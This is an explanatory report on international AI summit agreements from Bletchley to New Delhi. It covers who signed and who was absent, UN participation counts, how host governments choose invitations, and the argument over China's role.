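# Why some countries are absent from international AI safety agreements: invitations, small states and fragmented rules

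## What are international AI safety agreements, and what does it mean to be absent from one?

International AI safety agreements are texts and standing arrangements in which governments set out the risks they see in advanced artificial intelligence and how they plan to work together on them. Most date from after November 2023, when the British government held the first in a series of AI summits, at Bletchley Park. That summit focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No agreement includes every country, and a country may join one but not the next. The United Kingdom, for example, hosted the first summit, did not endorse the 2025 Paris text, and endorsed the 2026 New Delhi text.

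### Declarations, treaties, bodies and networks

A declaration is usually a political text that governments endorse without taking on legal duties. The best-known AI example is the Bletchley Declaration. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, governments often choose the word "declaration" to show that they are stating aspirations rather than accepting obligations. A few declarations are nonetheless treaties, such as the one Britain and China made about Hong Kong in 1984, because the parties intended to create legal rights and duties. The governments at the AI summits appear to have had no such intention. When the European Union had to decide whether to back the Paris text, the Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treated it as an "NBI", or non-binding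 instrument. Member states received the request on 5 February 2025 and had until noon the next day to answer yes or no.

A treaty binds a state in international law once the state has ratified it or acceded to it (explained below). The AI example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it covers much more than frontier AI.

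Signing a treaty does not make a state a full party to it until the state also ratifies it, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio explains in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), roughly "easy to sign, harder to keep". Before ratification, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a state that has signed to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and it was still not in force in September 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatures and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. The Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, so all three required member-state ratifications are still missing.

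A membership body is an organisation that countries join, rather than a text they endorse. One example is the Global Partnership on AI, a standing group of governments that work together on AI policy. Another is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which is older and much broader and has its own AI principles. Members help write whatever such a body publishes, while non-members can at most endorse it afterwards.

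Countries also cooperate through networks of AI safety institutes. An AI safety institute, whatever its current name, is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Ten of these bodies, from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, belong to a network that was until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego, with Britain as coordinator. The network does technical work. Britain's institute, AISI, reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the members met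 in Seoul this year and completed their first guide to good practice, which is for outside evaluators who test AI models. The network rests on a mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by ISED, the Canadian industry ministry. The statement uses the words "we plan" to describe what the members intend to do.

International AI rules form what political scientists call a regime complex, meaning several overlapping agreements and bodies on one subject, with no single authority in charge of them all. In a May 2026 survey, the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, listed the G7, the G20, the BRICS group and various United Nations agencies among those convening AI meetings. The UN had by then added a scientific panel of forty experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A country may therefore be absent from one part of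 the complex and active in another.

### The summits and what governments promised at them

The Bletchley Park summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI risks and to develop their own national policies in response, collaborating where they saw fit. They also agreed to meet again in 2024.

The AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain chaired jointly on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced three texts and two groups of signatories. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, in which they backed the creation of AI safety institutes, and an annex on linking those institutes in a network. On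 the second day, ministers from a larger group of countries adopted a Ministerial Statement. In its most concrete passage, they planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit.

The AI Action Summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the summit's statement with its list of signatories. The statement contains no thresholds. Its six priorities are wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, jobs, environmental sustainability and international coordination. A short paragraph near the end covers safety. There, the signatories commend the two earlier summits and note the voluntary commitments launched at them.

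The subject moved further towards development in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration has seven "chakras", or pillars, among them access to AI resources, economic growth, skills and energy efficiency. The pillar closest to the original theme is "Secure and Trusted AI", where the endorsing governments recognise the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures and suitable policy frameworks. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), in the copy published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, contains the word "voluntary" ten times but does not contain "safety" or "frontier". The customary label "AI safety agreements" therefore fits Bletchley and Seoul much better than New Delhi, and a country that cared mainly about safety had less at stake in the later texts.

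Switzerland will host the next summit, the fifth, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The United Arab Emirates is due to host the following one in 2028, as the Indian outlet BOOM reported in *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, used the announcement to urge smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers do not end up governing AI among themselves.

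### What a signatory of the Bletchley Declaration undertakes

Much of the first text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), consists of shared opinions, though people on both sides of the argument about absence tend to overstate its wording. Governments "affirm" that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. They "recognise" that countries should consider a proportionate approach to regulation, and they "welcome" work already under way elsewhere. A government that agrees to these statements records a view without promising any action.

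The text contains four commitments, each introduced by the verb "resolve". Governments resolve to work together on trustworthy AI through existing international forums, to step up their cooperation on frontier risks and extend it to more countries, to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and to keep a global dialogue going. A government could honour all four without changing its domestic law. The text comes closest to regulation where governments resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, but each government decides for itself what is appropriate. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" appears five times, and the passage on national policies adds that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances".

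The declaration's strongest language is about the developers of frontier AI, who the governments say have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through testing. But the governments only "encourage" transparency about companies' plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities.

The declaration does not contain the word "shall", the usual verb for a treaty duty. It provides for no budget, secretariat, inspections, penalties or procedure for joining and leaving, and its only date is in the promise to meet again in 2024. Signatories do not have to test any model, share any information or stop any project. A country missing from the list of signatories has therefore not escaped any legal duty, and its government can still do on its own everything the declaration describes.

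"Signatory" is used loosely here to mean a government listed under a text as a supporter, whether or not anyone physically signed it. The Paris list is headed "Signatory countries", but the New Delhi list is headed "Endorsing countries/international organizations" and the Bletchley list is introduced with "The countries represented were". Bletchley therefore has a single list for both the countries that attended and the countries that agreed. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is consistent with this, as it reports that the countries attending agreed to the declaration.

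### Five ways of being absent

Absence means only that a country is not listed on an agreement's text. At least five situations can lead to this, and each would leave different evidence in the record.

1. The host did not invite the country. The proof would be the host's invitation list, or a letter or official briefing in which either government states that no invitation went out. A list of who attended is not enough.
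2. The host invited the country and nobody came. This takes two documents, the invitation and an attendance list without the country on it. A letter declining the invitation would be better still, because it might give the reason.
3. The country was present and would not sign. Attendance lists can establish the presence, but the unwillingness has to come from a government statement or a reliable account of the talks. The United States and Britain in Paris are the plainest case. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported on the day that both had held back and that neither had immediately explained why, so at that point the public record showed the fact and left the motive open.
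4. The country stood outside the body that wrote the text. A membership list or a list of the negotiating parties would prove it. For the AI convention, the negotiators were the Council of Europe's 46 members, the European Union and 11 other countries, according to the AI auditing firm BABL AI in *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. Everyone else was outside.
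5. The country has not joined yet. The text is open to it, and its government is still deciding or has not got round to it. A cabinet paper or a pending approval would show this at the time; otherwise one learns it afterwards, from the date of a late signature. Canada and Japan helped to negotiate the AI convention and then signed it only in February 2025, five months after it opened. Anyone who had read the list that December and concluded that the two had refused would have been wrong.

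A country can move from one of these situations to another. If it was not invited to a summit, it may still be able to join the agreement a year later, and after that the lack of an invitation no longer explains its absence.

How easily a country can join late depends on the type of agreement. A state that did not sign a treaty can join by accession, which means accepting a treaty others have already negotiated, with the same legal effect as ratification. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of select depositary terms*, accession is possible only if the treaty allows it or all the parties agree. The Council of Europe says that countries from all over the world will be eligible to join its AI convention once it is in force, so for now an outsider that wanted to accede would have to wait. Declarations have no accession procedure, and a country joins late simply by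 having its name added. New Zealand was added to the Bletchley page in October 2024. French officials left the Paris text open to further countries, and an Indian government notice is titled *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. A list of signatories is therefore reliable only as of the date it was copied.

A missing name alone does not show which of the five situations applies, as the Seoul texts illustrate. Seventeen countries, including India, Kenya and New Zealand, are on the ministers' statement but not on the leaders' declaration of the day before. Their absence from the declaration doesn't mean they refused to sign it, because a smaller group produced that text. China is on neither. *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024), from the American think tank Brookings, notes that China attended the Seoul summit without signing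 the Seoul Declaration. It calls the reason "not entirely clear" and suggests that Beijing may be reluctant to join arrangements it sees as Western-centric. That may well be right, but confirming it would take a Chinese statement or an account of what the hosts put to the Chinese delegation.

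## Which countries have signed, and which are missing?

The most quoted figures on missing countries come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The UN formed this group of experts, who served in a personal capacity, in October 2023 to recommend how governments should handle AI internationally. The group counted how many of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN each of the UN's 193 member states was party to. Seven countries were party to all seven, and 118 were party to none.

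### The United Nations count

The sample consisted of:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministers' statement (2024)

Between the two extremes, 2 countries were party to six initiatives, 5 to five, 7 to four, 10 to three, 23 to two and 21 to one. In total, 75 countries were party to at least one initiative, and 44 of them were party to only one or two.

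The experts did not count a country as involved just because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. They therefore did not count Austria and Poland as parties to Bletchley, although the EU was one. They also left out regional initiatives and the UN's own texts, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, so the figure of 118 measures absence only from initiatives outside the UN, and a country among the 118 may have been quite active on AI at the UN.

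Only the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) had the full score of seven. No other country could have reached it, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers. Another came from the G20. New Zealand belongs to neither group, so it could have scored at most five, however keen its government was. The list of countries with a full score mostly reflects which initiatives were sampled, and is weak evidence about any country's willingness to cooperate.

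The figure of 118 is more robust, since taking part in just one of the seven initiatives was enough to keep a country out of that count, but it still depends on which initiatives were sampled. Europe's near-perfect record owes much to the Council of Europe's drafting group, which included all 46 of the Council's members. San Marino and Andorra were at neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul summit and belong to neither the OECD nor the G20, so they almost certainly count as involved only because of the drafting group.

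### How Paris and New Delhi change the picture

The UN figures were out of date by 2025, but people have kept quoting them as current. The UN's press release, quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, referred to "seven recent prominent AI governance initiatives". A year later, the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) described the same seven countries as parties to "all the current significant global AI governance initiatives". The United States and Britain had declined to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, as the German broadcaster DW (2025) reported, while China had backed it. If Paris and New Delhi were added to the sample, only Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan would still be parties to every initiative.

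The number of countries party to none of the initiatives also falls, from 118 to about 87. The table shows where the change occurred. Its last column is an estimate, because the UN chart gives totals without naming the 118 countries. It is based on matching the Paris and New Delhi lists against the membership of the seven earlier initiatives.

| UN regional group | Countries | Party to none of the seven (2024) | Party to none once Paris and New Delhi count too |
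|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and others | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 18 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 29 |
| African | 54 | 48 | 39 |
| All | 193 | 118 | 87 |

("Western European and others" is the group in which the UN places the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.)

Of the 31 newcomers, only five signed in Paris: Cambodia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Morocco and Thailand. The other 26 joined in New Delhi, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Iran, Nepal, Sri Lanka and Tanzania. The ranking of regions by participation hardly changed. Nearly three-quarters of African countries still have not joined any of the nine initiatives, compared with just over half of those in the Asia-Pacific group. Every country in the Western group has joined at least one.

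### Who signed the summit texts

The numbers below come from the official lists of signatories. The Bletchley list is the UK government's page, last updated on 13 February 2025. For Seoul, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the annex to the Seoul Declaration, lists the leaders' group, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists the ministers' group. The lists for Paris and New Delhi need some explanation, which follows the table.

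| Text | Date | Countries at launch | Countries on the latest list | Other signatories | Countries outside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 | 29 (October 2024) | EU | 23 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | 10 | 10 | EU | 7 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 | 27 | EU | 22 |
| Paris statement | 10–11 February 2025 | 58 | 58 | EU, African Union Commission | 31 |
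| New Delhi Declaration | 18–19 February 2026 | 86 | 89 (late February 2026) | EU, International Fund for Agricultural Development | 62 |

New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit and about a month after the UN experts published their count.

For Paris, the *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), issued by the Élysée, the French president's office, lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, including the Vatican, which is not a UN member, and two organisations. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada has the same names. The American think tank CSIS gives a total of 61 countries and regional blocs in *France's AI Action Summit*, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) gives 62 signatories in *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*. Late additions may explain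 the difference. The Reuters journalists Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported that the Élysée said on the day that more countries might sign in the hours after the event.

The number of endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration rose from 88 to 91 in about a week. The Indian public broadcaster's news service announced 88 on 21 February 2026 (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said these were 86 countries and two international organisations (Deccan Chronicle, *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026), though the figure was often taken to mean 88 countries. His ministry then added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, bringing the total to 91 (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). The copy on the Indian information portal Vikaspedia also lists 91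 (*New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*).

The 91 endorsements came from 89 countries and two organisations, the EU and the agricultural fund, which is a UN agency. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives the total as "89 countries and the EU", which omits the fund. The copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade has only 89 entries because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two latecomers. Fiji is number 24 on that alphabetical list and New Zealand is number 56.

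The last column of the table corrects for differences in how the lists record EU members. At Bletchley, six were listed by name and the other 21 were covered only by the EU's entry, while Paris and New Delhi listed all 27 individually. This change explains most of the apparent doubling from Bletchley to Paris. Outside the EU, the list grew from 22 countries at Bletchley's launch to 31, and one of the additions, New Zealand, had already joined Bletchley by then. The growth from Paris to New Delhi came from outside the EU, where the number of countries doubled from 31 to 62.

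Countries also drop off from one text to the next. Brazil, China and Ireland signed the Bletchley text but are missing from the Seoul ministers' statement, which added Mexico and New Zealand. Six Bletchley countries are missing from the Paris text: the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The press paid much more attention to the first two than to the other four. All the Bletchley countries except Nigeria and Türkiye signed the New Delhi text, but seven of the Paris countries did not: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. Nigeria is the oddest of these seven cases because it had signed the Bletchley, Seoul ministers' and Paris texts.

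Together, the five lists contain 96 of the UN's 193 members. The other 97 are not all small or poor, and include Argentina, Colombia, Ghana, Malaysia, Pakistan and Vietnam. (The total of 97 is higher than the 87 above because the UN's sample also counted countries, including Argentina and Georgia, through bodies such as the G20 and the Council of Europe.) Fiji is the only one of the UN's twelve Pacific island states on any of the lists.

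### Ten countries compared

Eight countries are on all five texts: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The table compares two of them with eight other countries.

| Country | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul leaders 2024 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| China | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
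| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| India | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Zealand | Joined October 2024 | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rwanda | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fiji | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

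New Zealand is now listed on the same texts as India, Kenya and Rwanda, but it did not appear on the Bletchley page until October 2024. Singapore, which has about as many people as New Zealand, is listed on every text, so size alone does not keep a country off. Fiji's single entry is recent, and it is on the text that has the least to do with frontier AI.

Only Bletchley and New Delhi have both the United States and China.

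### The limits of counting signatures

A text can attract more signatories because it commits them to less. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, for example, 28 countries agreed to the broad declaration. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from the second day about governments working with AI companies on testing, lists only ten of them and the EU. The other 18 included Brazil, China, India and Kenya. The same ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration the following May.

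The New Delhi declaration has the longest list of endorsers and the loosest wording. The endorsing governments "take note" of something six times, usually a voluntary platform or a set of guiding principles. In diplomatic usage, the phrase acknowledges that a document exists without approving it, so a government could endorse the declaration and join none of the platforms. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments. RSF made a similar complaint about the Paris text, welcoming its mention of information integrity but saying that it stopped short of concrete measures.

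Two cases do not fit this pattern, though. In Seoul, the larger group made the more specific commitment. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that the 27 countries on the ministers' statement agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, including the use of AI in building biological and chemical weapons. The ten leaders had promised nothing so definite the day before. In Paris, the United States and Britain did not sign a text that required very little of them, although they had signed both Seoul texts, so something other than the level of obligation must have mattered to them.

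The number of signatories also depends on the size of the meeting. According to CSIS, the British government capped its Bletchley summit at 100 people representing 30 countries, while the Paris summit had more than 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries. The Bletchley list could therefore hardly have been longer. Every country that attended Bletchley is on its list, compared with fewer than 60 of the more than 100 countries represented in Paris. Comparing these shares is also unfair, because the Paris participants included companies, researchers and civil society groups. Some countries may have had no official there, so one cannot conclude that forty-odd governments attended and refused to sign.

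A list of signatories also doesn't show how much influence each government had on the wording. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a copy of the Paris text that officials sent to the member states on 7 February, three days before the summit opened. It begins "Participants from XX countries". A revised draft of the Indian text, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), has the word "number" in brackets in place of the total. Both texts were fully drafted before anyone knew how many countries would sign. European governments saw the drafts early, although the documents do not show whether they changed anything. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the New Delhi text after its publication and could only accept it as it stood.

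A count of signatories doesn't show how involved each country was. Australian officials sat on the steering committee and in the working groups that led the Paris outcomes, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), yet Australia has one line on the list, the same as Monaco. Malaysia co-chaired official side events in Paris with Australia but is on none of the five lists. Nine of the 58 countries on the Paris list, including Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, were also founding members of the new platform for public-interest AI, the statement's most tangible product, but this appears only in a footnote to the Élysée's version.

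Finally, a count gives every country the same weight, although very few have companies that build frontier models. The 2023 testing statement listed ten countries, including the United States, and the participants included the leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The Paris statement listed nearly six times as many countries, but not the United States, where five of those companies have their headquarters, or Britain, where Google DeepMind is based.

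## Who decides which countries are invited to an AI summit?

The host government decides which countries to invite. AI summits have no founding treaty, membership or secretariat, so nobody else can send invitations or hear appeals from countries left out. There is also no settled way to choose the host. Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only during the New Delhi summit, as Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) note in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*.

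### From the theme to the list of names

The host first settles the summit's theme, which affects the guest list as well as the agenda. A host whose subject is dangerous capabilities in frontier models can justify inviting only countries with some expertise in them, while almost every country has a claim to attend a summit on access to AI. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who helped to organise Bletchley as the prime minister's representative, said that South Korea and France agreed to hold the second and third summits on the understanding that these would be about AI safety. When an MP asked him a week after Bletchley whether the later summits would keep to that subject, he replied, "It will be for the hosts", in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

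The host then draws up the guest list and sends a draft text to at least some of the governments on it. For Bletchley, this stage took about eight weeks. Clifford and a second representative, Jonathan Black, began discussions with other countries in early September 2023, according to the UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said on 2 November that the governments had agreed and published the declaration the day before, when the summit opened. Most of the bargaining must therefore have taken place before the ministers arrived. Clifford told the MPs that the meaning of "frontier AI" had been contentious at the outset, and that open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, had come up in the work on the declaration. The Paris and New Delhi hosts also had their texts drafted in advance,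 as the European Union's copies show.

In practice, a country can change the text only before the summit opens, and only if the host has sent it the draft. After that, it can mostly just agree or decline. The host then publishes the names of those that agreed.

A country that missed the drafting can add its name later, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley text, but it has to accept the wording as it stands. It can also take its case to the next host, who will be starting a new draft. This can work, but slowly. Clifford said that the place of poorer countries in a market with very few makers of AI models came up often at Bletchley. The issue had little effect on the declaration, but just over two years later it was close to the centre of the New Delhi summit, hosted by India, which had been a guest at Bletchley. Emran Mian, the senior British official who gave evidence alongside Clifford,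 acknowledged the advantage of hosting: "We set a lot of the tram lines by hosting the first one."

An invitation to Bletchley gave countries a chance to edit the text. The organisers also asked each of the 28 countries that attended to nominate an expert to the panel for a new report on the science of AI safety. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the panel.

The four hosts have used their powers very differently. In the table, the numbers of people come from *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026). The Seoul figures are numbers of signatories.

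| Summit | Who could attend | Size | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Invited guests | About 100 people | Risks from frontier AI |
| Seoul, 2024 | Invited guests, in a leaders' session and a ministers' session | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, 2025 | Invited guests | More than 1,000 people | "Action", including access, jobs and the environment |
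| New Delhi, 2026 | Anyone, for most of the event | 600,000 recorded participants | "Impact", including access, growth and skills |

### Bletchley and the dispute over China

The British government gave two reasons for keeping the summit small. It wanted expertise, and its introduction to the summit promised a small number of countries, companies and researchers "who have already done thinking in this area". It also thought a limit of around 100 participants was necessary for focus. Clifford also blamed the size of the building, and wrote that the limit meant "making very tough decisions about invitations", as reported in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The size of the building is a weak reason, since the government chose the venue. Viscount Camrose, who spoke for the government on AI, seems to have regarded the lack of space as a useful excuse.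 In an interview with UKTN (2023), he called it a downside of Bletchley Park but said it gave his department "real focus and discipline" over attendance and the agenda.

Governments shared those places with other organisations. The UK government's list of confirmed guests, also headed *AI Safety Summit* (2023) and last updated on the eve of the meeting, has 27 foreign governments, 40 companies and industry groups, 46 academic and civil society bodies and seven multilateral organisations. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African governments on it, Brazil was the only one from Latin America, and India was the only one from South Asia. Six EU countries, all in western Europe, had their own seats, while Poland, Romania and the rest had to rely on the European Commission. The list included nobody from the Pacific islands, the Caribbean or Central Asia.

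The list is better evidence of who was invited than of who came. It includes New Zealand, which was not on the declaration when it appeared the next day, and omits Chile, which is on the declaration.

The organisers described their choices in three different ways, which makes it hard to infer a rule. The official introduction referred to countries that had already thought about the subject, while Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, spoke of "the countries most advanced in using it". After the summit, he was pleased that the signatories came from every continent. A country such as Estonia, known for its digital government, might have met the first two criteria and still been left out because Europe already had plenty of seats. The organisers probably weighed all three, along with diplomatic considerations they did not mention. *AI Safety Summit*, the minister's written answer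 (Bhatti, 2023), shows that an MP was still asking the government to publish the invitation list three weeks after the summit.

China's invitation caused the loudest argument. Early descriptions of the summit had limited it to "like-minded countries", according to a Financial Times report reposted by Today in the Markets. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, defended the invitation at the UN General Assembly that autumn but admitted that the government was still "working through" the form of China's participation. Japan, among others, criticised the invitation, Huw Roberts wrote in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of expert views from RUSI, a British defence think tank. The most prominent critic in Britain was Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister. In a letter quoted in HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence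 Summit*, she urged him to withdraw the invitation and wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit. She also stressed the need to work with allies, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023).

In a ministerial reply in the UK Parliament's *China* (2023), the government said, in roughly these words, that it could not protect the public from AI risks while excluding one of the leading AI nations. Sunak made the same argument in both his speeches. There was also a practical argument for inviting China. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that was itself invited, reported in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that several people it consulted thought the summit might be the only chance to bring China into productive talks. The OECD, the G7 and any meeting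 called by the United States would exclude China by default, and the UN might be too slow.

Truss's objection is a weak argument against the declaration, because the text contained no commitments for China to break. It would have been a much stronger argument against an agreement to share information about dangerous models, and the organisers in effect agreed with her on this. They held two separate sessions on the second day. Ministers from all 28 countries, including China, discussed the science report in one. Sunak chaired the other without China, and there ten countries, the EU and nine AI companies agreed on testing new models before release.

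Clifford denied that this was a snub. He told the MPs that the organisers had always intended a session for like-minded countries only. He called it "less about a disagreement, and more a jurisdictional issue", because Chinese AI companies did not serve Western customers and Western companies did not serve Chinese customers, so the two groups of governments had different companies to test. But he also said that "quite intrusive safety testing" needed aligned values and a long habit of security cooperation, which is a political criterion. Clifford was one of the organisers, speaking a week later, and had reason to make the arrangement look planned. Still, his account helps explain a report from the time. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, noted that China's vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had been in closed meetings on the second day without public acknowledgement.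 If Clifford was right, Wu was in the ministers' session and not in Sunak's.

### Seoul's two tables

The Seoul hosts organised the whole summit around this division. On the first day, Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired a leaders' session by video and also invited a few company heads, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Ministers from the larger group met in person the next day. Each session had its own text, so the texts a government could sign depended on the sessions it was invited to.

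The opening line of the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists the leaders' group as the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. The same group had agreed on model testing at Bletchley, and the hosts seem to have simply carried it over. If so, a country such as New Zealand, which took part only at ministerial level, could not have joined the leaders by doing more on AI safety between November and May.

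According to the UK government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the organisers planned to ask a limited number of participants in the leaders' session to report on how they were fulfilling the commitments made at Bletchley. This was a modest form of accountability, but Hickok and colleagues found no formal system for tracking promises from one summit to the next.

China's government signed neither text, but the Chinese company Zhipu was one of 16 companies that signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul. Brookings thought Beijing was probably testing what would happen if its leading AI firms signed such commitments while the government itself held back.

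### Wider doors in Paris and New Delhi, and less about safety

The French organisers invited ten times as many people as the British had to Bletchley and, before the summit, ran a steering committee and working groups open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Indian summit was the first that people could attend without an invitation. Its figure of 600,000 participants is not really comparable with Bletchley's 100, because most of them were members of the public who took no part in negotiations.

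Safety became a smaller part of the summits' agendas over the same period. It was the whole subject of Bletchley, one of three themes in Seoul, a short paragraph in the Paris statement, and part of a pillar about "secure and trusted" AI in New Delhi. Alanoca and Okolo see New Delhi as a continuation of Paris and describe "a clear move away from governance and safety toward innovation" and the promotion of national AI companies.

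The order of events does not fit well with the idea that the longer guest list diluted the safety agenda. The hosts had already added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda in Seoul, where, according to Brookings, the range of countries was much the same as at Bletchley. By late 2024, before the guest list grew, Brookings was warning that the organisers would find it hard to keep the summits focused on safety. Alanoca and Okolo recall that the Paris summit fell in Donald Trump's first hundred days back in office, amid what they call "deregulatory fever" and hostility to talk of safety. Even if the French had invited only the ten countries from Sunak's session, the United States would have been one of them, and a text about frontier risks would probably not have survived.

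Inviting more countries may still have influenced the agenda. Many of the newer participants have no frontier AI companies to supervise and a strong interest in affordable access to AI, so a host who wants them to sign has good reason to include access in the text. The Indian government presumably also wanted a development agenda regardless of who attended.

### The case for a short list and the case for a long one

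Speed was the organisers' main argument for keeping Bletchley small. Clifford told the MPs that the next generation of models would arrive in 2024 and that the meeting had to come first. He worried about relying on the UN's new advisory body because "these things traditionally take a long time". He had joined the department about ten weeks earlier, and he still got 28 governments to agree on a text. Few people would expect 193 to agree on one that quickly, although the Indian hosts later got 86 countries to back a less substantive text.

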